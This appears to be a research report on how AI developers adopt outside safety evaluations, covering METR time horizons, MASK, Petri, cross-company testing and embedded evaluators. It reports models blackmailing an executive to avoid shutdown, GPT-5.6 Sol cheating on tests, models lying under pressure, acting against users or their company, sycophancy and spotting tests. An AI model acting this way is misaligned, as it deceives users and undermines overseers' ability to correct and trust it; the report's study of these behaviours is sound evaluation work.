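Government bodies now recommend similar detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators document their methods, the model's configuration and the uncertainty of the results.

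### What biological benchmarks leave out

A company can run a benchmark as its authors intended and still learn little about the danger it is worried about. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, examined the biological tests of eight companies. Benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions graded automatically, made up four of Anthropic's ten tests, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five. Four other companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not disclosed whether they had run any biological tests.

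The benchmarks omit much of what makes a biological weapon hard to build. They cannot test hands-on skills, and they barely touch on the need for a well-equipped laboratory. The errors in ProtocolQA are also artificial, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI's written version shares these weaknesses because OpenAI changed only the form of the answer. Ho and Berg consider the virology test substantially more informative because it covers practical knowledge relevant to making viruses.

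For these reasons, Ho and Berg regard a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous. Other kinds of test, such as trials that measure how much an AI model helps people with a task, could fill some of the gaps, but companies describe these tests in less detail and seldom run one another's. Outsiders can at least compare a company's version of VCT with the original, which they can't do with a private test.

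### Testing the model and testing the product

A company may also run the right questions on something other than the product its customers use. Researchers usually send benchmark questions through an API, an interface that lets a program exchange text with a model. Most people use a chat website, where the developer may add its own instructions, filters and search tools. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant's answers through the API and the ChatGPT website. They used 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. On each interface, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 answers in total.

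Without search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API, scoring 79.1% against 81.9% on BBQ and 85.9% against 88.5% on SafetyBench. Web search lowered all four scores. On SafetyBench, it reduced the API's score to 80.6% and the website's to 84.4%, which put the website ahead. A developer who reported only the API score without search would have overstated the accuracy of the website with search by about 4 points on SafetyBench and 6 on BBQ.

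Much of the variation occurred even when the interface stayed the same. Depending on the test and conditions, the model gave different answers across its three runs for 6% to 21% of questions. On BBQ without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, two website answers 10%, and an API answer and a website answer 13%. Switching interfaces therefore added about 3 to 4 percentage points of disagreement on that test.

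Some of the paper's interpretations go beyond its data. Encarnación and colleagues describe the website's answers on SafetyBench without search as roughly half as likely to be correct as the API's, but that is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, and the actual gap was 2.6 points. They also warn that a guardrail is useless if users can get past it by asking again. This is a serious concern in principle, but the model declined to answer only six times in the whole study, on four questions about age, religion or race. The study covered one family of models, used without logging in, and two multiple-choice tests. The differences between the interfaces might be larger or smaller in long conversations about dangerous subjects.

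Whether to test the finished product depends on what the tester wants to learn. Testers need the whole product, including its filters and search tools, to learn what customers will see. But they need the safeguards off to learn what a model could do for someone who got around them. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter disabled.

Safeguards also complicate the scoring. On a SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those may have been the easier ones. Readers need the refusal rate as well as the score, because if SecureBio had marked refusals as wrong, Claude Opus 4's low score would have mostly reflected refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

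### When a changed test is a better test

Whether a change improves a test depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if a company wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, failure on an easy test is stronger evidence than failure on a hard one. The easier, single-answer form of the virology test could have given reassurance if o3 had scored below the human average. But o3 scored well above it, so OpenAI needed the harder form to see how far the model had advanced.

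The written version of ProtocolQA carries the opposite risk, because a harder test lowers a model's score and a company could present the low score as evidence of safety. OpenAI reduced that risk by giving scientists the same written questions. Comparing models' written answers with human scores on the multiple-choice version would have made the models look weaker than they were.

A developer that changes a test, like one that uses a private test, can also publish its score on the original. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends this for tools. An outside organisation would test each model once with the company's own set-up and once with a standard one.

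Some departures from a test's design have more mundane causes. The same essay describes the weeks before a release as chaotic, and imagines a company that plans ten runs of a test, loses three to technical faults and reports the average of only five runs. Using fewer runs only makes the score less precise, and a sentence in the system card would be enough to warn readers. Since seven runs worked, the company should also say how it chose the five. If it picked them after seeing the scores, the average could be too high.

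## How does a method get from a paper into a company's own testing?

The best-documented cases involve methods that a company can run almost immediately, such as a set of scored questions or open-source software. xAI adapted two of these for its own testing, the honesty benchmark MASK and Anthropic's auditing tool Petri. METR's time horizon is better known, but most of its known users work outside the companies whose models they test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but each company ran its own tests, so neither had to learn the other's.

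### METR's time horizon

METR is a non-profit group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the horizon estimates human time rather than how long the model runs, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

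To compute it, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and research tasks. The tasks came from two existing collections and a set of 66 new, shorter ones. METR then had each model attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*, because the chance is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1. It would complete 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, and 20% of tasks that take them four hours. Its 80% horizon would therefore be only 15 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, draws attention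 to this gap between the two horizons in METR's results.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These figures depend partly on the shape of the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for models by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who uses the method on a new set of tasks should check the shape of the curve again.

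### Quoting the trend and applying the method

In June 2026, Anthropic quoted METR's trend in *When AI builds itself*. It gave a doubling time of roughly four months and wrote that, if the trend held, in 2027 models could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. Anthropic was using METR's finding, and could make the projection from the published results without timing anybody or fitting a curve.

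The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the method to its own tests of hacking skills. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. In a year, that length would almost triple at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

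AISI kept the idea of comparing a model's success with human working time but changed some details. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that the February estimate used 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The stricter success rate probably does not explain the faster trend, because the November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. The token limit matters more, because a model that runs out of tokens might have finished the task with a higher limit.

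AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The cyber estimates presumably inform officials, but AISI has not linked them to a particular decision about a model.

OpenAI's case is less clear. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like METR, OpenAI describes tasks by how long they take people, but METR's method also requires measuring those times and finding the success rate for tasks of each length. One of OpenAI's charts, reproduced in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, shows growth in several categories of research activity rather than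 success rates by task length. METR may well have influenced how OpenAI thinks about progress, but the announcement is not good evidence that OpenAI has adopted the method.

Cost may help explain why people quote the trend more often than they apply the method. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that METR's method requires a separate study of human working times for each benchmark. It proposes estimating a task's difficulty from the performance of many models instead, then using tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. If that works, a company could estimate time horizons for its own tasks without hiring people to do each one.

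### How METR's results inform judgements about models

Companies can also get a time horizon without running the test themselves, by giving METR access to a model. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It used this estimate in judging that the model was an incremental improvement and posed a low risk of automating AI research or copying itself without permission. The judgement was METR's, so it does not show that OpenAI would have delayed the model if the horizon had been longer.

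The evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much a single scoring rule can matter. METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version it calls "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. On its standard set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating attempts from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated. R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted from treating those attempts in different ways.

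| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same attempts. The longest tasks have a large effect on where the curve falls to 50%, and METR has few of them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Counting cheating as success on long tasks pushes the 50% point far beyond the range that METR can test. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids having to score them, but it also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats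 so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still believed that Sol was not far above the best existing models, so it must have based that judgement on more than the time horizon. METR's usual rule is reasonable if the aim is to measure useful work, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring has not done the task. The rule is less suitable for setting a limit on what a model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. A company reporting its own time horizon would need to say which rule it used.

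### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

In June 2025 Anthropic published scenarios to test for what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately acts against the organisation it works for. In the best-known scenario, the model handles email at a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test records whether the model tries to blackmail him. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and released the code so other companies could repeat the experiment.

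When Anthropic runs its agentic misalignment scenarios on a rival's model, that doesn't mean the rival has adopted them. A system card in which another developer reports its own results would be better evidence. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) comes close. It includes tests of whether Grok acts against the company using it when that company's aims are highly unethical, such as deliberately flooding a village. The theme resembles Anthropic's, but xAI does not name the scenarios, so their influence on xAI is plausible but undocumented.

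### Petri at xAI

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates this kind of testing. A person writes a short description of a situation. One AI model, the auditor, then invents the details, plays the users and supplies the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that AISI had used a pre-release version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

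In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI writes that it ran an alignment audit with "an internal tool built off of Petri 2.0", which Anthropic had published earlier in 2026. xAI's staff wrote the starting scenarios by hand and revised the software to make the simulated situations more realistic. They reported how often each unwanted behaviour appeared.

| Behaviour in xAI's audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
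|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperating with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Endorsing a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Acting against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Acting against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Mentioning that it may be in a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

xAI explains the rise to 32% as a side effect of training Grok to follow the system prompt better. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives the model before a conversation starts. xAI published this result even though it was unfavourable. The last row affects how far a reader can trust the others, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. xAI acknowledges that Grok might also recognise tests without saying so.

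The card omits the number of scenarios, a complete example, and the name of the model that did the scoring, so an outsider who downloads Petri can repeat the general procedure but not xAI's audit. xAI also did not set a score that would have stopped the release. On the grades of adoption set out earlier, this is an adapted method with no documented effect on the release decision.

It is unclear whether xAI, which now publishes as SpaceXAI, still uses Petri. The reference lists in its Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 model cards do not include Petri, and the cards' sections on behaviour contain no results from an alignment audit.

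### How MASK measures lying

MASK tests whether a model will say something it does not believe when pressured to lie. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a 2025 post announcing the benchmark, describes a public set of 1,000 scenarios and results for 30 models.

In each test, the tester first puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The answer counts as a lie if the model's belief is consistent and the answer contradicts it. This separates lying from ignorance, because a model that is sincerely wrong gives the same wrong answer both times. According to *The MASK Benchmark*, another post about the work, models under pressure lied in 20% to 60% of cases.

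### MASK as a release threshold

xAI gave MASK an unusually strong role. In February 2025 its *RMF Draft* (2025), a draft of its risk management framework, still had placeholders such as "X%" where thresholds for misuse benchmarks would go. The August version had a number for honesty. xAI (2025) wrote that its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK. xAI (2025) kept the criterion when it revised the framework in December.

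This test was published and had a numerical threshold announced in advance, as a blocking evaluation requires. However, xAI's own results suggest that the threshold blocked little.

| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Below 50% |
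| Grok 4.1 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

The first failure appeared in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which xAI dated 26 August, six days after the framework. xAI wrote that the 71.9% score did not pose serious concerns, because the model was meant for programming and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That is a fair point about the risk, but the sentence that sets the threshold makes no exception for programming models, and xAI acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general chat. The second failure was Grok 4 Fast, which scored 63% without its reasoning step, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers.

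Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, with a deception rate just under the 50% threshold. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI writes that training a model to be honest reduces deception and that it trained Grok 4.1 this way. Yet The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that the rate rose from Grok 4's 43% to 49% with reasoning. With 1,000 questions, a rate of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or less more than one time in four. A threshold for a release decision should allow for this sampling error, for example by requiring the whole confidence interval to fall below 50%.

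The threshold was also lenient. It was near the top of the range that the test's developers had found in existing models, and a model could pass while lying in almost half of the scenarios. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. Most of the scenarios involve things like misleading statements to the public. A model might refuse to lie for an employer but still resist being shut down, or it might lie on request but be easy to control. MASK is better suited to measuring honesty, which matters for other reasons.

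### The current version

xAI (2026) published a new version of its framework, effective from 30 June, that no longer names MASK or gives a numerical threshold. It refers instead to "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control and to an overall judgement based on all the available evidence. That judgement could take more into account than a single honesty score, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit, as they could with Grok Code Fast 1.

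SpaceXAI still uses a form of the test. In the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* it calls the result a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Its new version, MASK-Rectified, changes the scoring so that an answer does not count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, so the rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 is not comparable with the 27% for Grok 4.20.

There is a good argument for the change. A model that plays a villain in a story says false things without deceiving anyone, and a test that counted these as lies would measure acting. But MASK creates pressure to lie partly by giving the model a job. If a business tells the model to act as its spokesman and deny a fault in a product, one grader could call the denial role-play and another could call it a lie that would deceive customers. The score depends heavily on how the grader classifies such answers. SpaceXAI could have shown the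 effect by scoring the same answers both ways, but its card gives only the new score, so readers cannot tell whether Grok 4.5 would have passed the old threshold.

The rate rose to 1.90% in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. If the revised test still has about 1,000 questions, that is 19 lies instead of 7, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

xAI is not the only developer to use MASK. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reproduces a chart of MASK results that Anthropic published for that model. Its rates and xAI's later ones are not directly comparable, because of xAI's changes.

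### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In an unusual exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August 2025. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that normally apply to customers so the tests would reveal more about the models themselves.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual accuracy and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but did less well against some jailbreaks. They refused to answer up to 70% of the factual questions, whereas OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

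Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini using its agentic misalignment scenarios, among others, and an AI auditor that worked much as Petri does. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models or o3 to help simulated users with harmful requests. Anthropic found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in every model from both companies except o3.

All of these models were already on sale, so the results could not have stopped their release. The results could still have affected the training of later models, but a company can act on such findings without adopting the other company's tests.

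The exercise also didn't require either company to adopt the other's tests, because each ran its own tests on the other's models and shared the findings. To use the other's tests afterwards, a company would also have needed the questions, software and scoring instructions. The August reports came out too early to show whether either company went on to use the other's tests. A later system card in which OpenAI reported its own results on one of Anthropic's tests, or the reverse, would be much better evidence, and without one, later use is only a possibility.

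### The role of Inspect

Open-source software makes it easier for organisations to share tests. Inspect, which AISI developed, handles tasks common to most evaluations, such as sending prompts to a model, letting it use tools, and recording and scoring what it does. A researcher who writes a test for Inspect can pass it to anyone who uses the software, and the recipient can run it on a different model by changing a setting. Petri runs on Inspect.

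xAI wrote in the Grok Code Fast 1 card that it used Inspect for CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. MASK is available in the same format. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a page in a public collection of tests for the software, gives the commands needed to install and run it, although users must first request access to the questions. xAI could therefore have run MASK in this way, but it has not said that it did.

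Ready-made software also helps a company follow the published method closely, because it includes scoring rules and default settings that a paper may describe only briefly. It doesn't guarantee this, since a company can edit the code, as xAI did with Petri. Software helps less with the time horizon. It can run the tasks and fit the curve, but people still have to do the tasks to provide the human times.

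### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the public record documents | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | xAI built an audit tool from Petri and ran CyBench in Inspect | xAI ran MASK in Inspect |
| Ready-made scored test | xAI and Anthropic reported MASK results, and xAI set a threshold | They chose MASK because it was easy to run |
| Adviser who helped write the test | An author of MASK advised xAI | He persuaded xAI to use it |
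| Direct exchange | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models | Either company kept the other's tests |
| Published description | AISI applied time horizons to its own cyber tasks | OpenAI based its research measurements on METR's method |

The adviser in the third row is Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of MASK and the head of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Time's *Dan Hendrycks* reported that xAI had named him its safety adviser in 2023. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography from April 2025, still lists him in that role, with a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares in the company. He was therefore in a good position to recommend MASK a few months before it appeared in xAI's framework.

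The Grok 4.20 card offers some further support for this explanation. xAI evaluated the model with published tests from ten works, and Hendrycks co-authored five of them: MASK, the virology test VCT, WMDP, AgentHarm and Humanity's Last Exam. But other developers also use some of these tests, including VCT and MASK, so xAI might have chosen them without him. An account by someone involved in the decision would be better evidence than a count of authors.

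xAI's choices also show that a company can adopt a rival's test without any direct exchange. For Grok 4.20, it used a sycophancy test from a 2023 Anthropic paper and MakeMeSay, a test from OpenAI in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. xAI used its own Grok 3 Mini as the model to be tricked. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. Those two scores can be compared with each other, but not with results from games against a different opponent.

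Some adopted methods become hard to recognise. Anthropic's sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI describes a very similar "internal benchmark" that measures the average fall in accuracy. SpaceXAI may have written this benchmark independently, but if it developed it from Anthropic's test, a count of named benchmarks would miss the adoption.

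## What changes when outside evaluators bring their own methods into a company?

xAI's own staff chose MASK, edited it and decided which scores to print. When an outside evaluator tests a company's model, the evaluator's staff make most of those choices. The company has less room to pick a flattering version of the test, but it may receive only a verdict and never learn to run the test itself. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. These arrangements could leave more behind than a short test before a release does, but by late November there was little public sign that they had.

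### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, divides outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. These functions differ in how much of a method they can transfer.

In confirmation, an outside evaluator checks the developer's own tests. The evaluator may rerun them with the same prompts and scoring, examine whether they measure the right thing, or trace the argument from the results to a conclusion about safety. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a set of hacking puzzles tests the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. The company keeps its method, with corrections such as extra scenarios or a less subjective scoring guide. In one public case, METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. In October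 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

Sometimes an outside review changes only the argument that a company builds on its tests, which can make the reasoning sounder. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages withheld from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

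Robustness means that the outsider applies different methods, as METR did when it ran its time-horizon tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could take up a whole method this way, but only if the evaluator hands over the tasks and the scoring. Evaluators have a good reason not to, since the questions could end up in training data. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an extreme form of withholding them, a double-blind evaluation on encrypted hardware. The two sides agree in advance on the code the hardware will run, so they can learn the result without reading each other's data. The developer gets a trustworthy score but nothing it could use to repeat the test. One such test, run with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

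In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff that the company lacks, for instance by designing a test in a specialised field. A company would presumably keep a test it had commissioned, so supplementation is the function most likely to give it a new method. But the Forum describes this function as less concerned with evaluating claims about a model's safety, so a company may learn most from the outsiders who are least involved in checking its claims.

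### From informal pilots to longer access

In 2024 outside testing was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes METR as saying that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but had no formal arrangements with it that committed them to providing access. According to *GPT-4o system card*, OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research, which studies scheming, to test GPT-4o only after releasing the text version. By 2025 evaluators were getting earlier access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside evaluators had received early versions of o3 and the final candidates for release.

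Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that evaluators still often had limited access to models, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The public had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own external testing.

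Too little time can also force evaluators to change their methods. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to analyse that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

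### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Anthropic set out its system on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact some material, but the evaluators may challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators at the third level also get access like an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those at the second.

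METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report. METR assesses risks, incidents and safety practices independently. Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

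An earlier version of the Reuters report, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. In the later version, customer data, privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. This matters because METR could base a judgement on evidence that Anthropic later removes from the public report, but not on evidence it never sees.

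SecureBio, which designed the virology test VCT, is at the first level. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. This is a narrow form of confirmation, and Anthropic has said it would consider wider access and publication rights afterwards.

Accenture, a consulting company, has a less settled role. Its AI business, Faculty, is to red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise of access "comparable to an employee's", including the chance to observe models during training. Anthropic also said that details were "still being worked out". A month later, it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as at an early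 stage, with more limited access and publication rights. This suggests that Accenture's employee-like access was still only planned.

These dates also explain why press accounts differ on which evaluator came first. Anthropic named Accenture on 18 September, while it was still in talks with METR. METR was the first evaluator whose employee-level access Anthropic described as already in place. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had also begun examining Anthropic's internal data on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. But in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

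### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Each agreement covers a specific question. OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under September's White House accord. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | Question | Access | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, some researchers | Apollo runs its own tests of four agreed claims |
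| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they miss? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Transluce reviews OpenAI's tests and can run its own |
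| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Internal models and systems | Goodfire uses its own software platform |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding good results. In the Forum's terms, METR's assessment of reinforcement learning is mainly a robustness exercise, Transluce's work is mainly confirmation, and Goodfire's is close to supplementation. Apollo's work combines robustness and confirmation. One of its four claims is that strong evaluations do not bring out attempts at subversion, and to check this, Apollo has to judge OpenAI's evidence as well as produce its own.

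Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The length of the METR and Goodfire engagements is less clear. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. METR had also argued that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has.

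The agreements also differ on publication. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can judge. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR's publication rights are less clear than Apollo's.

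If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

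Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under the published terms, none of the four has the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September, and METR has much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

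### What redaction leaves

METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic was roughly 100 pages long when submitted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report came from the project that began in August, under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The evidence included scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and about 15 staff interviews, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

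McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR could still describe its access and state which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, so readers know where they must trust its judgement.

Anthropic has METR's full report and can learn from all of the analysis, but other companies and independent researchers see a redacted version that gives the conclusion and only part of the method. Redaction may therefore keep a method developed inside one company from spreading to others, even when the evaluator would be glad to share it.

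### The dispute over independence

Payment is the most obvious concern. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. AI companies do give it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026.

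It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire for the new work. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors money or subsidised computing power, with no payment tied to a favourable result.

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment should depend on its findings. Anthropic can pay Accenture directly and still meet the last condition, as long as the fee is the same whether the findings are favorable or unfavorable.

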